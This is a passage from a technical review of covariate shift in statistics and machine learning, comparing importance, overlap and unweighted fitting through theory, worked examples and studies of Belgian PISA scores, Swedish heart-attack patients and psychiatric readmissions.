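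Suppose a treatment adds 2 points to the outcome in cell A and 1 point in B, but subtracts 1 point in C. The best rule treats people in A and B but not C. Changing the number of people in each cell changes the rule's average benefit but not which rule is best. Kallus proves more generally that if the available rules include one that picks the best action for everyone, reweighting the population with positive weights leaves the set of best rules unchanged. The analyst can therefore choose the population in which the rules are easiest to compare. With two actions and equal noise, the best choice is given by overlap weights, which give the most weight to people who could plausibly have received either action.

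The result can fail when the available rules are too simple. Suppose the only options are to treat everyone or no one. In the example, the average benefit is +1.6 in the source, +1.0 in the overlap population and −0.1 in the target. Treating everyone is therefore best in the source and the overlap population, but treating no one is best in the target. An analyst who optimised for the overlap population would choose the wrong rule for the target.

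Kallus considers treatment rules especially suited to retargeting because the user needs a good rule more than an unbiased or easily interpreted estimate of its value. Some difference between the training population and the population where the rule will be used is also often unavoidable.

Half of the retargeting argument carries over to prediction. If the model class contains the true relation, weighting does not change what the fit converges to, so the analyst can choose weights for precision alone. But the most precise weights for prediction differ from those for a treatment rule. A treatment rule depends on the contrast between treated and untreated people, and both have outcomes, so the formula for a difference applies. A predictor fitted by least squares depends on one labelled sample, for which equal weights are the most precise if the noise is constant. For prediction, the argument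 therefore leads to no weighting, which agrees with Shimodaira's result for correct models.

### Between importance weights and overlap weights

An analyst seldom knows whether the available rules are good enough for retargeting. Chen, Huling and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Sample Weighting to Facilitate Individualized Treatment Rule Learning*, therefore constructed weights that can move between the two extremes. Their source contains treated and untreated patients with outcomes, and their target contains only covariates. The weights minimise

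α [D(treated, target)² + D(untreated, target)²] + (1 − α) D(treated, untreated)² + (λ/n²) Σ w_i²

Here n is the number of source rows, and D, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two samples' weighted averages of the same function, over a wide class of smooth functions. The terms multiplied by α penalise differences between each treatment group and the target, while the term multiplied by 1 − α penalises only differences between the treatment groups. The last term penalises a small effective sample size.

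As the samples grow, the weights converge to overlap weights if α = 0 and to importance weights if α > 0. In this setting, the importance weights also adjust for who received treatment. In samples of ordinary size, however, changing α moves the weights smoothly between overlap weights and importance weights. The method chooses α and λ by resampling the data.

"Overlap" here has yet another meaning, the overlap between treated and untreated patients within the source. At α = 0 the target sample has no influence on the weights, so they do not correct covariate shift. They are safe only if the best rule is the same in both populations.

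Chen and colleagues tested the weights in several settings, simulating each 500 times with 1,600 people and using rules that split people along a straight line. When the best possible boundary was a straight line and the treatment groups overlapped reasonably well, overlap weights did best and the new weights did nearly as well. When the best boundary was curved, the new weights did best and overlap weights led to a poorer rule for the target. Importance weights sometimes gave excellent rules but were unreliable from sample to sample. The chosen values of α were close to 0.1 in the setting where treated and untreated people's covariates differed most.

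They also used records of 6,361 intensive-care patients with sepsis to learn who should have a heart ultrasound. Scanning everyone was associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points in 28-day survival, and the best rules achieved about 8. When the researchers sampled the data so that the source and target had different covariate distributions, overlap weights did better than weights that matched the target. They take this as a sign that a linear rule was adequate for these patients, which is when retargeting should work.

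A predictor has only one labelled group, so there is no second treatment group to balance. The corresponding problem is kernel mean matching with a penalty on uneven weights:

D(source, target)² + (λ/n²) Σ w_i²

A small λ gives weights close to the density ratio, and a very large one makes them equal. The natural range for prediction therefore runs from importance weights to equal weights, with overlap weights in between. Relative density ratios cover the same range as α goes from 0 to 1, and they are bounded when α > 0. An analyst can choose α by importance-weighted cross-validation, as with an exponent. Ordinary overlap weights set α to the target's share of the data, and there is no reason to expect that share to be the best choice.

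### When the overlap population is the population of interest

Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is often worth studying in its own right. In medicine, it is mostly patients who might receive either treatment, perhaps because doctors disagree about how to treat them, and research on those patients may be the most useful. An earlier working paper by Crump and colleagues used the same population as a technical device for handling poor overlap.

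In their comparison of medical spending by White and Asian Americans, inverse-probability weighting gave one Asian woman with a body-mass index of 55.4 a third of the total weight of 1,446 Asian respondents. With overlap weights, nobody had more than 0.09%. The estimated difference in yearly spending was $2,253 (standard error $735) with inverse-probability weights and $1,274 (standard error $226) with overlap weights. The overlap estimate is much more precise, but it describes people whose characteristics are common in both groups, so anyone who wanted the difference for a wider population could not simply substitute it.

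The substitution is harder to justify for prediction. A clinic where 60% of patients are over 70 has to make predictions for those patients. Stable estimates do not make a model suitable for that clinic if it was tuned to a population where 17% are over 70. Cai and colleagues use the shared population to split up a loss of accuracy, but they call that population "a fictitious quantity".

Overlap weighting can still be a reasonable choice if the target sample does not represent a definite population. If a developer has covariates from a few clinics that happened to cooperate, and expects to sell the model to other clinics, matching those few exactly has little value. Accuracy among the kinds of patients found in both datasets may be more useful to know. The overlap population may also suit a user who plans to withhold predictions for people unlike those in the source, although trimming gives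 a clearer rule for whom to exclude. Overlap weights have no cutoff, so a reader cannot tell from the formula who is in the population.

An analyst who uses the overlap population should therefore publish its covariate means next to those of the source and target, along with the value of π or α used to compute the weights. In the three-cell example, the analyst should present 18.5% as the error rate for a population that is 32% under 50 and 17% over 70.

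## When weighting improves a predictor

Weighting moves a fit towards the target population at the cost of precision. It lowers target error if three premises hold:

1. The distribution of Y given X is the same in the source and the target.
2. The model class is too limited to follow the true relation everywhere, so its best fit depends on the mix of covariates.
3. The source sample is large enough for the reduction in bias to outweigh the added variance.

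### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the age bands A, B and C of the three-cell example are coded as x = 0, 1 and 2, and the mean outcome is x², which gives means of 0, 1 and 4. The analyst fits a straight line by least squares. No line passes through all three means, so the weights determine how far the fitted line is from each one. The table shows the line that each choice of weights gives with unlimited data. The overlap weights are calculated for source and target samples of equal size.

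| Weights | Predictions in A, B and C | Squared bias in the target | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08, 1.43, 2.93 | 0.74 | 6.4 |
| Overlap | −0.37, 1.47, 3.31 | 0.37 | 7.3 |
| Importance | −0.80, 1.53, 3.87 | 0.16 | 11.8 |

The squared bias is the squared gap between the line and the true means, averaged over the target population. No straight line has a squared bias below 0.16.

The noise term describes how far random variation in the outcomes moves the line. If outcomes scatter around their means with variance σ², a fit to n source rows has an extra target error of about σ²/n times the noise term. The term comes from the covariance formula of Zhang and colleagues, applied here to any weights w:

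Tr(Σ_T Σ_w⁻¹ V_w Σ_w⁻¹), where Σ_T = E_T[hhᵀ], Σ_w = E_S[w hhᵀ] and V_w = E_S[w² hhᵀ]

Here h is the vector (1, x), and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The full formula also has a term for the line's poor fit to the curve. The figures below omit it because it adds less than 3% in this example when σ = 5.

Adding the squared bias to the noise gives the target error above the unavoidable σ². With σ = 5, which is a lot of noise for means between 0 and 4, the totals are:

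| Source rows | No weights | Overlap weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.75 | 4.92 | 7.56 |
| 200 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Training without weights is best below about 59 rows, overlap weights are best from there to about 547, and importance weights are best beyond that. The lower threshold is rough, because 59 rows would include only about three people from cell C, too few for a large-sample formula to be reliable. Both thresholds are proportional to σ². With σ = 10, importance weights would need about 2,200 rows to be the best choice.

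The second premise fails if the true relation is a straight line. All three fits then have zero bias and only the noise terms remain, so the unweighted fit does best at every sample size.

The second premise also fails if the analyst chooses a better model. With a squared term, the model can match all three means. The fit in each cell is then the average of that cell's outcomes, whatever the weights, with no bias and a noise term of 13.3. This curve beats the importance-weighted line from about 234 rows and the overlap-weighted line from about 411. Importance weights overtake overlap weights only at 547 rows, so with the curve available, the importance-weighted line is never the best choice. It therefore makes sense to try a richer model before weighting, though this is not always possible. A hospital may need a score that staff can add up by hand, and with dozens of covariates there may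 be too little data to fit every curve and interaction.

Suppose the first premise fails, and the mean outcome of people over 70 is 4 in the source but only 2 in the target, perhaps because the target has a better treatment. Importance weighting then raises the squared bias in the target from 0.58 to 2.24, because it pulls the line towards source outcomes that do not apply there. More data would not help. The unweighted line does better by luck, since it was already too low in cell C. If the target mean were 6 instead, weighting would help.

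### When the model is correct

It may seem odd that a fit to mostly young people can be the best available for a mostly old population. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short derivation. Suppose the model describes the distribution of Y given x by a density p_θ(y | x), and the true density is the one with θ = θ*. At any single x, the expected log-likelihoods differ by

E[log p_θ*(Y | x)] − E[log p_θ(Y | x)] = KL(p_θ* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

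KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameter is therefore the best choice at every x, and so for any mix of x values. The source and target risks have the same minimiser, and the analyst can estimate it from whichever population has the labels. The source data must still determine the parameter. If everyone in the source were under 50, every slope would fit the data equally well.

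How quickly the unweighted fit approaches θ* depends on both populations. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess target risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most

c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant and d is the number of parameters. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss curves around θ* in the source and in the target. The inverse of I_S gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T converts errors in the parameters into target loss. A direction in which the source data vary little and the target data vary a lot is therefore expensive. For a straight line with constant noise, the trace is the noise term for unweighted least squares, which is 6.4 in the three-cell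 example.

They also proved a matching lower bound. For any method, there are true parameter values at which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). The bound holds even for methods that know both covariate distributions exactly, so knowing the density ratio would not change the rate. Shimodaira had shown only that equal weights are best among weighted likelihood methods, and only in the limit of large samples. The newer result covers all methods and finite samples, though the constant and the logarithm could still be improved.

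The upper bound does not require the density ratio to be bounded, and this makes a large difference in practice. Suppose there are ten independent covariates, each with variance 1 in both populations and a mean that differs by half a standard deviation. For a correct linear model without an intercept, the trace is 12.5, compared with 10 if there were no shift. With importance weights, the corresponding noise term is about 148. Both methods converge to the same answer, but compared with no shift, unweighted least squares needs 25% more data and importance weighting needs nearly 15 times as much.

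These guarantees require a minimum sample size that grows with the number of parameters. For linear regression, it ranges from order d for a small shift to order d³ for a large one. Ge and colleagues argue that correct models are increasingly relevant because modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. That description of modern models is plausible, but the theorems require the training loss to have a single minimum and the Fisher information to be invertible. They do not cover a network with more parameters than training rows, which generally satisfies neither condition.

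### When the model is wrong

With a misspecified model, no single θ is best at every x. Shimodaira showed that unweighted maximum likelihood then converges to the parameter with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth in the source, while importance weighting converges to the one with the smallest average divergence in the target. The difference between them is a bias that more source data will not remove. In the straight-line example, the squared bias is 0.74 without weighting and 0.16 with it.

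For finite samples, Ge and colleagues bound the excess risk of the importance-weighted fit, measured against the best parameter for the target, by

c × Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

H_w is the average curvature of the loss in the target, and G_w is the source average of r² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The squared ratio in G_w causes the extra variance. Unlike the bound for correct models, this one requires the density ratio to have an upper limit. If the model is correct, Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), so weighting cannot help.

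They also show that weighted likelihood is optimal in some misspecified problems, but this result is much weaker than their result for correct models. The lower bound for correct models holds for every pair of populations and every model class that meets the conditions, while the bound for misspecified models holds only for sufficiently large n and for a pair of populations and a model class that they constructed for the purpose. It shows that no method can always beat importance weighting when the model is wrong, but another method can still do better for a particular wrong model and sample, as in the example of the straight line with 200 rows.

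Weighting helps only if the model is misspecified enough that the best source fit and the best target fit differ noticeably. If the mean outcomes had been 0, 1 and 2.2 instead of 0, 1 and 4, the departure from a straight line would be a tenth as large and the squared biases a hundredth as large. Importance weights would then overtake overlap weights only at about 55,000 rows.

### Kernel regression

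A flexible model should have little need for weights because it can follow the true relation almost anywhere. Kernel ridge regression is the flexible method with the most developed theory. It predicts with a sum of copies of a kernel, centred on the training rows, and chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ w_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions, so a larger λ gives a smoother fit. The kernel determines which functions are available. A linear kernel allows only straight lines, while a Gaussian kernel allows many different smooth curves.

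Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analysed this method with arbitrary weights. They proved that, under some conditions, the fit converges to the available function that is closest to the true relation in the population the weights produce. With overlap weights, that is the overlap population. The distance from the best target fit is at most

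√G × (an estimation error that shrinks with n) + (the distance between the two populations' best fits)

The estimation error grows with the size of the weights. G measures how badly the weighted source under-represents parts of the target, and is at most the largest ratio of the target density to the weighted source density. In the three-cell example, that ratio is 12 with no weights, 3.5 with overlap weights and 1 with importance weights. The largest weight, when the weights are scaled to average 1, rises from 1 with no weights to 3.4 with overlap weights and 12 with importance weights. If the available functions include the true relation, the last term is zero and the analyst can choose weights for stability alone. Otherwise, the last term remains however large the sample is.

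Gogolashvili and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian kernel and two true relations, one a smooth curve and the other close to a step. The source covariate was normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the target covariate had mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. This is a severe shift, which reduces the effective sample size under importance weighting to 4% of the rows. The unweighted fit was slightly better for the smooth curve when each method used its best λ, but weighting was better for the near-step. They also fitted polynomials to the smooth curve, and weighting clearly helped when the polynomial was a straight line.

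Weighting helped in the near-step case because the data were finite and the penalty kept the fit smooth. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any reasonable function, including a step, as closely as we like, so in theory even the unweighted fit would approach the true function with enough data and a small enough penalty.

### Why a penalty makes a rich model behave like a limited one

Suppose the analyst gives each cell its own mean, so the model is certainly correct, but adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared means. With plenty of data, the prediction for a cell is

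true mean × q/(q + λ)

where q is the cell's share of the total weight. At λ = 0.05, the prediction for cell C is 2.0 without weights, 3.1 with overlap weights and 3.7 with importance weights, when the true mean is 4. The penalty shrinks every cell, but it shrinks the cells with little weight the most. The model class is rich enough to fit all three means, but the penalised fit has to give something up, and the weights determine where.

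The analyst could also use a smaller penalty. Dividing λ by 12 and using no weights gives 3.7 in cell C as well. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, proved a general version of this. If the true relation is among the available functions and the density ratio never exceeds B, unweighted kernel ridge regression achieves nearly the best possible worst-case error, provided that λ is chosen correctly. For a common family of kernels, the right λ and the resulting error are

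λ = B^(−1/(2α+1)) × (σ² log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

error ≤ c × (σ² B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

where α measures the smoothness of the functions. The shift costs about as much as dividing the sample size by B. With α = 1 and B = 12, the penalty should be 44% of its usual size. The analyst needs to know B but not the density ratio itself.

Ordinary cross-validation on source data is unlikely to find this smaller penalty, because cell C contributes very little to the source error.

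Ma and colleagues also found that the form of the restriction matters. Instead of adding a penalty, an analyst can minimise the squared error over all functions with a norm no larger than that of the true relation. Without covariate shift, this method is as good as any. Under covariate shift it can be much worse than the penalised fit, with an error of at least a constant times B³/n² for some pairs of populations. If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), this error never falls below a fixed level, while the error of the penalised fit shrinks as n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. In their simulations of these cases, the norm of the penalised fit grew steadily with B, and the hard limit rules out those rougher functions. The restrictions on a flexible model must therefore be loose enough for the part of the target that the source barely covers, even when they already allow the true relation.

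If the density ratio has no upper limit, their guarantee for the unweighted fit no longer applies. They instead weight the rows by the density ratio, capped at √(nV²), where V² bounds the average squared ratio in the source. This again achieves nearly the best possible error for many kernels. In the three-cell example with 1,000 rows, the cap would be 87, far above the largest weight of 12, so it would change nothing.

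### Early stopping

Stopping the training of a model before it has converged restricts the fit in much the same way as a penalty. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, treat ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent as two versions of one method. Each splits the relation into components, some of which the weighted data determine more strongly than others. If s is the strength of a component, the two methods recover these fractions of it:

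- ridge regression: s/(s + λ)
- gradient descent stopped at time 1/λ: 1 − exp(−s/λ)

They prove convergence rates for importance-weighted versions of both, including cases where the true relation lies outside the available functions.

In the model with a separate mean for each cell, s is the cell's share of the weight. The table shows how the prediction for cell C, where the true mean is 4, starts at zero and changes during gradient descent.

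| Training time | No weights | Overlap weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The weights change how quickly the model learns about people over 70, but not what it eventually learns. Weighting would therefore give a large benefit if training stopped at time 5 and none if it stopped at time 200.

### Neural networks that fit their training data

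Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training row. If a network trained on squared error matches every outcome exactly, its loss is zero under any positive row weights, so weighting can't make one such fit score better than another.

Weighting also has less and less effect on a classifier as training continues, if the network can separate the classes perfectly. When the network classifies a row correctly by a wide margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). A weight of 12 makes the loss 12e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 2.5)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.5. The network can always lower the loss by widening the margins, so they keep growing and a fixed difference of 2.5 matters less. For linear models, earlier theory had shown that the boundary between the classes converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the training points are and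 not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this holds for realistic networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The weights favoured one class over the other by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks labelled more images as the favoured class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way.

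These weights depended on the class, as in a correction for label shift, not on the covariates. The explanation should also hold for weights that depend on the covariates, because a network that fits every row does so regardless of what determines the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to Kimura and Hino's summary, this account implies that weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, through the margins and the balance between source and target.

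Weighting loses its influence on a network that fits every training row, however well or badly the network predicts in the target, so the loss of influence does not show that the network needs no weights. A correct model needs none because it converges to the true relation, but a network that fits every training row has also fitted the noise in the outcomes and may still be wrong for new cases, particularly where source rows are sparse.

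An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence in the experiments. This fits the explanation, since the penalty stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton found the penalty's role troubling because it makes the amount of correction depend on a setting unrelated to the density ratio. The cell-mean model has the same property. At λ = 0.05, importance weights raise the prediction for cell C from 2.0 to 3.7, but at λ = 0.001 only from 3.92 to 3.99. An analyst who weights a network should therefore choose the penalty or the stopping time together with the weights, for instance by importance-weighted validation.

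### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) traced the early benefit of weighting step by step in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network had learned to separate the two common classes by step 40 and the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, but it didn't separate the two rare classes until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

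Their theory uses a simplified network trained on squared error. This network learns a distinction at a speed proportional to the distinction's strength in the training labels. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are about √R times as strong, so with R = 10 the network learns them about three times as fast. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the speeds roughly equal, but the weighted and unweighted networks still reach the same solution. The digit experiment is small and again concerns class weights, but the mechanism is the same as in the cell-mean model, where a cell's weight sets the speed of learning.

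Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated several of Byrd and Lipton's experiments with similar results and added an experiment on covariate shift. The task was to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks) when the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks differed between training and test data. Weighting made almost no difference, but this is little evidence about weighting, because all three methods, including a network trained without covariate shift, were right only about 50.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling animals from vehicles is normally easy for a network, so the low accuracy probably had another cause in the setup.

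The comparison by Jiao and colleagues, described earlier, is the strongest recent evidence that weights based on covariates can help a network. Weighting in the learned features always raised accuracy. The advantage mostly disappeared with pretrained networks, perhaps because pretraining had already given them features that work across both populations, leaving little bias for weighting to remove.

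## What happened when weighting was tried on real data

Without outcomes from the target population, an analyst cannot tell whether weighting helped the predictor. Researchers therefore test weighting on target populations whose outcomes are known. They keep those outcomes out of the training data and use them afterwards to score the predictors.

### Belgian students

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues tested their weights on students in Flanders and Wallonia who took the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Only Flanders took part in the optional section on financial literacy, so 5,675 Flemish students have financial literacy scores and 3,976 Walloon students do not. The researchers used maths and reading scores as stand-ins, because both groups have them and they correlate at about 0.8 with financial literacy in Flanders. They trained BART models on Flemish students to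 predict these scores, applied the models to Walloon students, and compared the predictions with the real scores. As a benchmark, they also trained a model on Walloon students and tested it on other Walloon students.

The table gives the root-mean-square error, in PISA points, for Walloon students. The OECD estimates that 40 points correspond to about a year of schooling.

| Training data | Maths | Reading |
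|---|---|---|
| Flemish students, no weights | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Flemish students, inverse-odds weights | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| Walloon students | 43.4 | 47.6 |

Weighting made the maths predictions slightly worse and the reading predictions clearly worse. (The study also reports R², but its reading figures do not fit the errors. An error of 52.1 with a standard deviation of 95.8 implies an R² of about 0.70, and the reported value is 0.87.)

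The weights in this table were the best of three sets. When the domain classifier used every covariate, the weighted errors were 66.6 in maths and 68.5 in reading. Two of those covariates, the number of computers per student and the school's autonomy, identify the region very well but are only weakly related to a student's scores, like the laboratory machine in the earlier example. Without them, the errors fell to 60.1 and 62.0. Keeping only the ten covariates most strongly associated with the outcome gave the errors in the table.

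The researchers then tried two remedies on the maths scores. One was to raise any weight below the 5th percentile to the 5th percentile and lower any weight above the 95th to the 95th. The other was to estimate the weights from principal components, a small number of combinations of the covariates that capture 80% of their variation. In this run, the unweighted model had an error of 51.5.

| Covariates used for the weights | Full weights | Extremes pulled in | Principal components | Both remedies |
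|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.6 | 64.1 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| All but computers and autonomy | 61.1 | 59.9 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| Ten most related to the outcome | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Both remedies reduced the error, but no version of the weights did better than using none. Making the weights less extreme reduces their variance, but it also brings the model closer to the unweighted one. The error could therefore have fallen because the variance was lower or because the weights had been moving the fit in the wrong direction.

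Weighting also made the model's uncertainty intervals less reliable. Intervals that should have contained 95% of Walloon maths scores contained 91% without weights, but only 38% with full weights based on all covariates. The best weighted version reached 89%. A likely reason is that, as explained earlier for weighted Bayesian fits, the model treats heavily weighted students as if their scores had very little noise.

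### Was there too little covariate shift to correct?

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest that weighting did not help because covariate shift was limited, since Flemish and Walloon students are well mixed in a two-dimensional map of the covariates. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can separate two populations in more than 30 dimensions even if they look mixed in two. The lack of improvement is also weak evidence of limited shift, because weighting can fail when the shift is so large that the weights are very noisy.

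The overlap scores suggest a substantial shift. When the classifier used all the covariates, it gave Flemish students scores very close to 1 and Walloon students scores close to 0. The researchers attribute this separation largely to variables unrelated to the outcome, such as the number of computers. That is reasonable, but a peak of Flemish students with high scores remained when the classifier used only the ten outcome-related covariates. Some of those covariates differ noticeably between the two groups. For example, 42% of Walloon students had repeated a grade, compared with 24% of Flemish students, and Walloon students had fewer educational resources at home by almost half a standard deviation.

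Comparison with the benchmark model also raises doubt about whether scores depended on the covariates in the same way in both regions. The benchmark was trained on about 3,600 Walloon students at a time and the Flemish models on more than 5,000 students, yet the unweighted Flemish model's mean squared error was 41% higher in maths and 20% higher in reading. If the relationship were the same in both regions, a model as flexible as BART should have come closer to the benchmark. The Flemish model also tended to predict higher maths scores for Walloon students than the benchmark did. Conditional shift would produce this pattern if, for example, Flemish students learned more maths than Walloon students with the same recorded characteristics.

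BART could also overpredict Walloon scores without conditional shift, because it pulls its predictions towards the average of its training data, and the Flemish average in maths is 27 points above the Walloon one. Good weights should reduce that kind of error, but these weights may have been too noisy to do so. Comparing the maths scores of Flemish and Walloon students with the same covariates would help distinguish the two explanations.

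The weighted and unweighted models predict almost the same average financial literacy score for Walloon students, 517.9 and 516.7. Their predictions for individual students differ more. The lowest is 58 from the weighted model and 159 from the unweighted one, and nobody can check which predictions are closer to the truth without Walloon scores.

### A simulation with three degrees of overlap

The same study includes a simulation in which covariate shift holds by design. Each source sample has 200 rows and each target sample has 150, with four covariates. In the most different version of the source, the covariates compare as follows:

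| Covariate | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | normal, mean 0, SD 3 | normal, mean 0, SD 9 |
| X₂ | normal, mean 5, SD 3 | normal, mean 9, SD 3 |
| X₃ | normal, mean −2, SD 4 | normal, mean 0, SD 1 |
| X₄ | successes in 4 trials, probability 0.3 | successes in 4 trials, probability 0.7 |

The researchers varied the overlap by drawing 100 of the 200 source rows from the target distribution in one scenario, 50 in a second and none in a third. They generated 40 datasets for each scenario. On average, weighted BART did worse than unweighted BART in the first two scenarios and better in the third.

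Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues attribute the losses to the noise that weighting adds, which outweighs its benefit when the shift is small. But the true weights vary most in the scenario where weighting won, in which no source rows follow the target distribution. The density ratio there has an infinite second moment, because the target variance of X₁ is nine times the source variance. (The researchers write that positivity keeps the weights bounded, but this scenario satisfies positivity and its ratio has no upper limit.) If half the source rows follow the target distribution, the source density is at least half the target density everywhere, so the ratio cannot exceed 2 and the effective sample size under the true weights is at least 100 rows. With 50 such rows, the ratio cannot exceed 4 and the effective sample size is at least 50 rows.

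The results must differ partly because the amount of bias to remove differed. The outcomes come from a BART model fitted to a formula in which people with X₄ above 2 get an extra amount equal to X₂, about 9 on average in the target. This group makes up 65% of the target. In a source sample of 200, it would have about 74 members in the scenario with the most overlap, 45 in the middle one and 17 in the one with the least. Seventy-four rows are plenty for BART to learn that the group is different. With 17, BART's prior, which favours small, smooth effects, is likely to shrink the estimated difference. Weighting counteracts this by giving the group more influence on the fit, as it did for cell C in the penalised fits.

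Estimation error may also have contributed, because the researchers had to estimate the weights from 350 rows, and estimated ratios can exceed 2 or 4 even when the true ratios cannot. In the scenario with an infinite second moment, the estimated weights are finite in every sample, so they act somewhat like capped weights.

### Swedish heart patients

Sometimes an analyst has outcomes from the target population, but too few to train a good model. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, used weighting to add older or less relevant records to such a sample. ("Case-mix shift" is a clinical name for covariate shift.) Their data cover 166,394 Swedish patients who went home after a heart attack. The outcome was a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days, which 351 patients (0.21%) had. The model was a logistic regression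 on seven variables, including age, sex, diabetes and how well the heart pumps.

Elayan and colleagues split the patients into a source set and a target set in nine ways and compared three models. The first weighted all patients equally, the second used only target patients, and the third used all patients, giving each target patient a weight of 1 and each source patient the density ratio capped at 1. These capped weights shift the source set towards patients common in both sets. The researchers capped the ratio because weights above 1 would make the sample look bigger than it is and the standard errors too small.

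Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, often because of overfitting. The researchers computed the slopes on the same patients they had used for training, so they corrected for this by repeating the whole procedure on 200 bootstrap samples. The table shows the four scenarios in which they created a shift in age.

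| Ages in source and target | Target records | Weighted | Target records only | All records, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping (18–80 and 57–103) | 20,000 | 0.98 | lower | lower |
| Overlapping (18–80 and 57–103) | 73,660 | 0.92 | 0.95 | below 0.95 |
| Separate (over 75, and 75 or under) | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 | lower |
| Separate (over 75, and 75 or under) | 67,678 | 0.94 | 0.94 | lower |

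Weighting gave the best slope when the age ranges overlapped and the target sample was small. At the overall event rate, 20,000 records contain about 42 cardiac arrests, which is very few for seven predictors. The source patients' capped weights added up to about 44,000, so these patients added roughly twice as much data as the target sample contained. The target sample of 73,660 records, with about 155 arrests, was large enough to use alone. The difference between slopes of 0.95 and 0.92 is small, however. A calibration slope based on 155 events has a standard error of roughly 0.08, although testing both models on the same patients removes some of that noise from the comparison.

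When the age ranges were separate, the source weights were almost zero, so the weighted model was the same as the one trained only on target records. This is sensible when positivity fails completely. The scenarios with overlapping ages have a milder violation, which is that nobody in the source is over 80. Before capping, the weights in the smaller of these scenarios added up to 73,772 for 92,734 source patients, an average of 0.80. We would expect an average like this if about a fifth of the target had no counterpart in the source.

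The model with equal weights for all patients was still the best at ranking them by risk in both overlapping scenarios. The event rate had also changed over time, which the weights cannot correct, so the researchers added an indicator for source membership to the models that used all the data. The indicator allows the overall risk to differ between source and target, but the models still assume that each predictor has the same effect in both.

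The remaining scenarios divided the patients by calendar year, without a deliberate shift. Weighting still gave a better slope than the alternatives, and Elayan and colleagues recommend using it routinely because they say it has no downside. But in the overlapping scenario with a large target sample, training on target records alone gave a better slope. One of the calendar scenarios also had only 5,000 target records, which would contain about ten cardiac arrests, so its results are weak evidence about which method is better. All nine scenarios come from one registry, and the researchers call for tests on other data.

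### Psychiatric readmissions

In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found signs of conditional shift across four Boston-area hospitals in the same health system. They used age, sex, race, length of stay and four groups of diagnoses to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days.

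Models that predicted readmission had an average F₁-score of 0.661 at the hospital that supplied their training data and 0.616 at other hospitals. (The F₁-score combines the share of readmissions that the model predicts with the share of its predicted readmissions that occur; 1 is perfect.) The patients differed between hospitals, so covariate shift was a plausible cause. Ren and colleagues estimated inverse-odds weights with logistic regression for each pair of hospitals and used them to retrain the models. For both logistic regression and random forests, almost none of the scores improved substantially, and some got worse.

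The coefficients may explain this result. The table gives them as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, from separate logistic regressions at three of the hospitals. An odds ratio above 1 means a higher chance of readmission, with the other predictors held fixed.

| Predictor | Massachusetts General | McLean | Brigham and Women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra day in hospital | 0.981 (0.978–0.984) | 1.000 (1.000–1.001) | 1.013 (1.005–1.023) |
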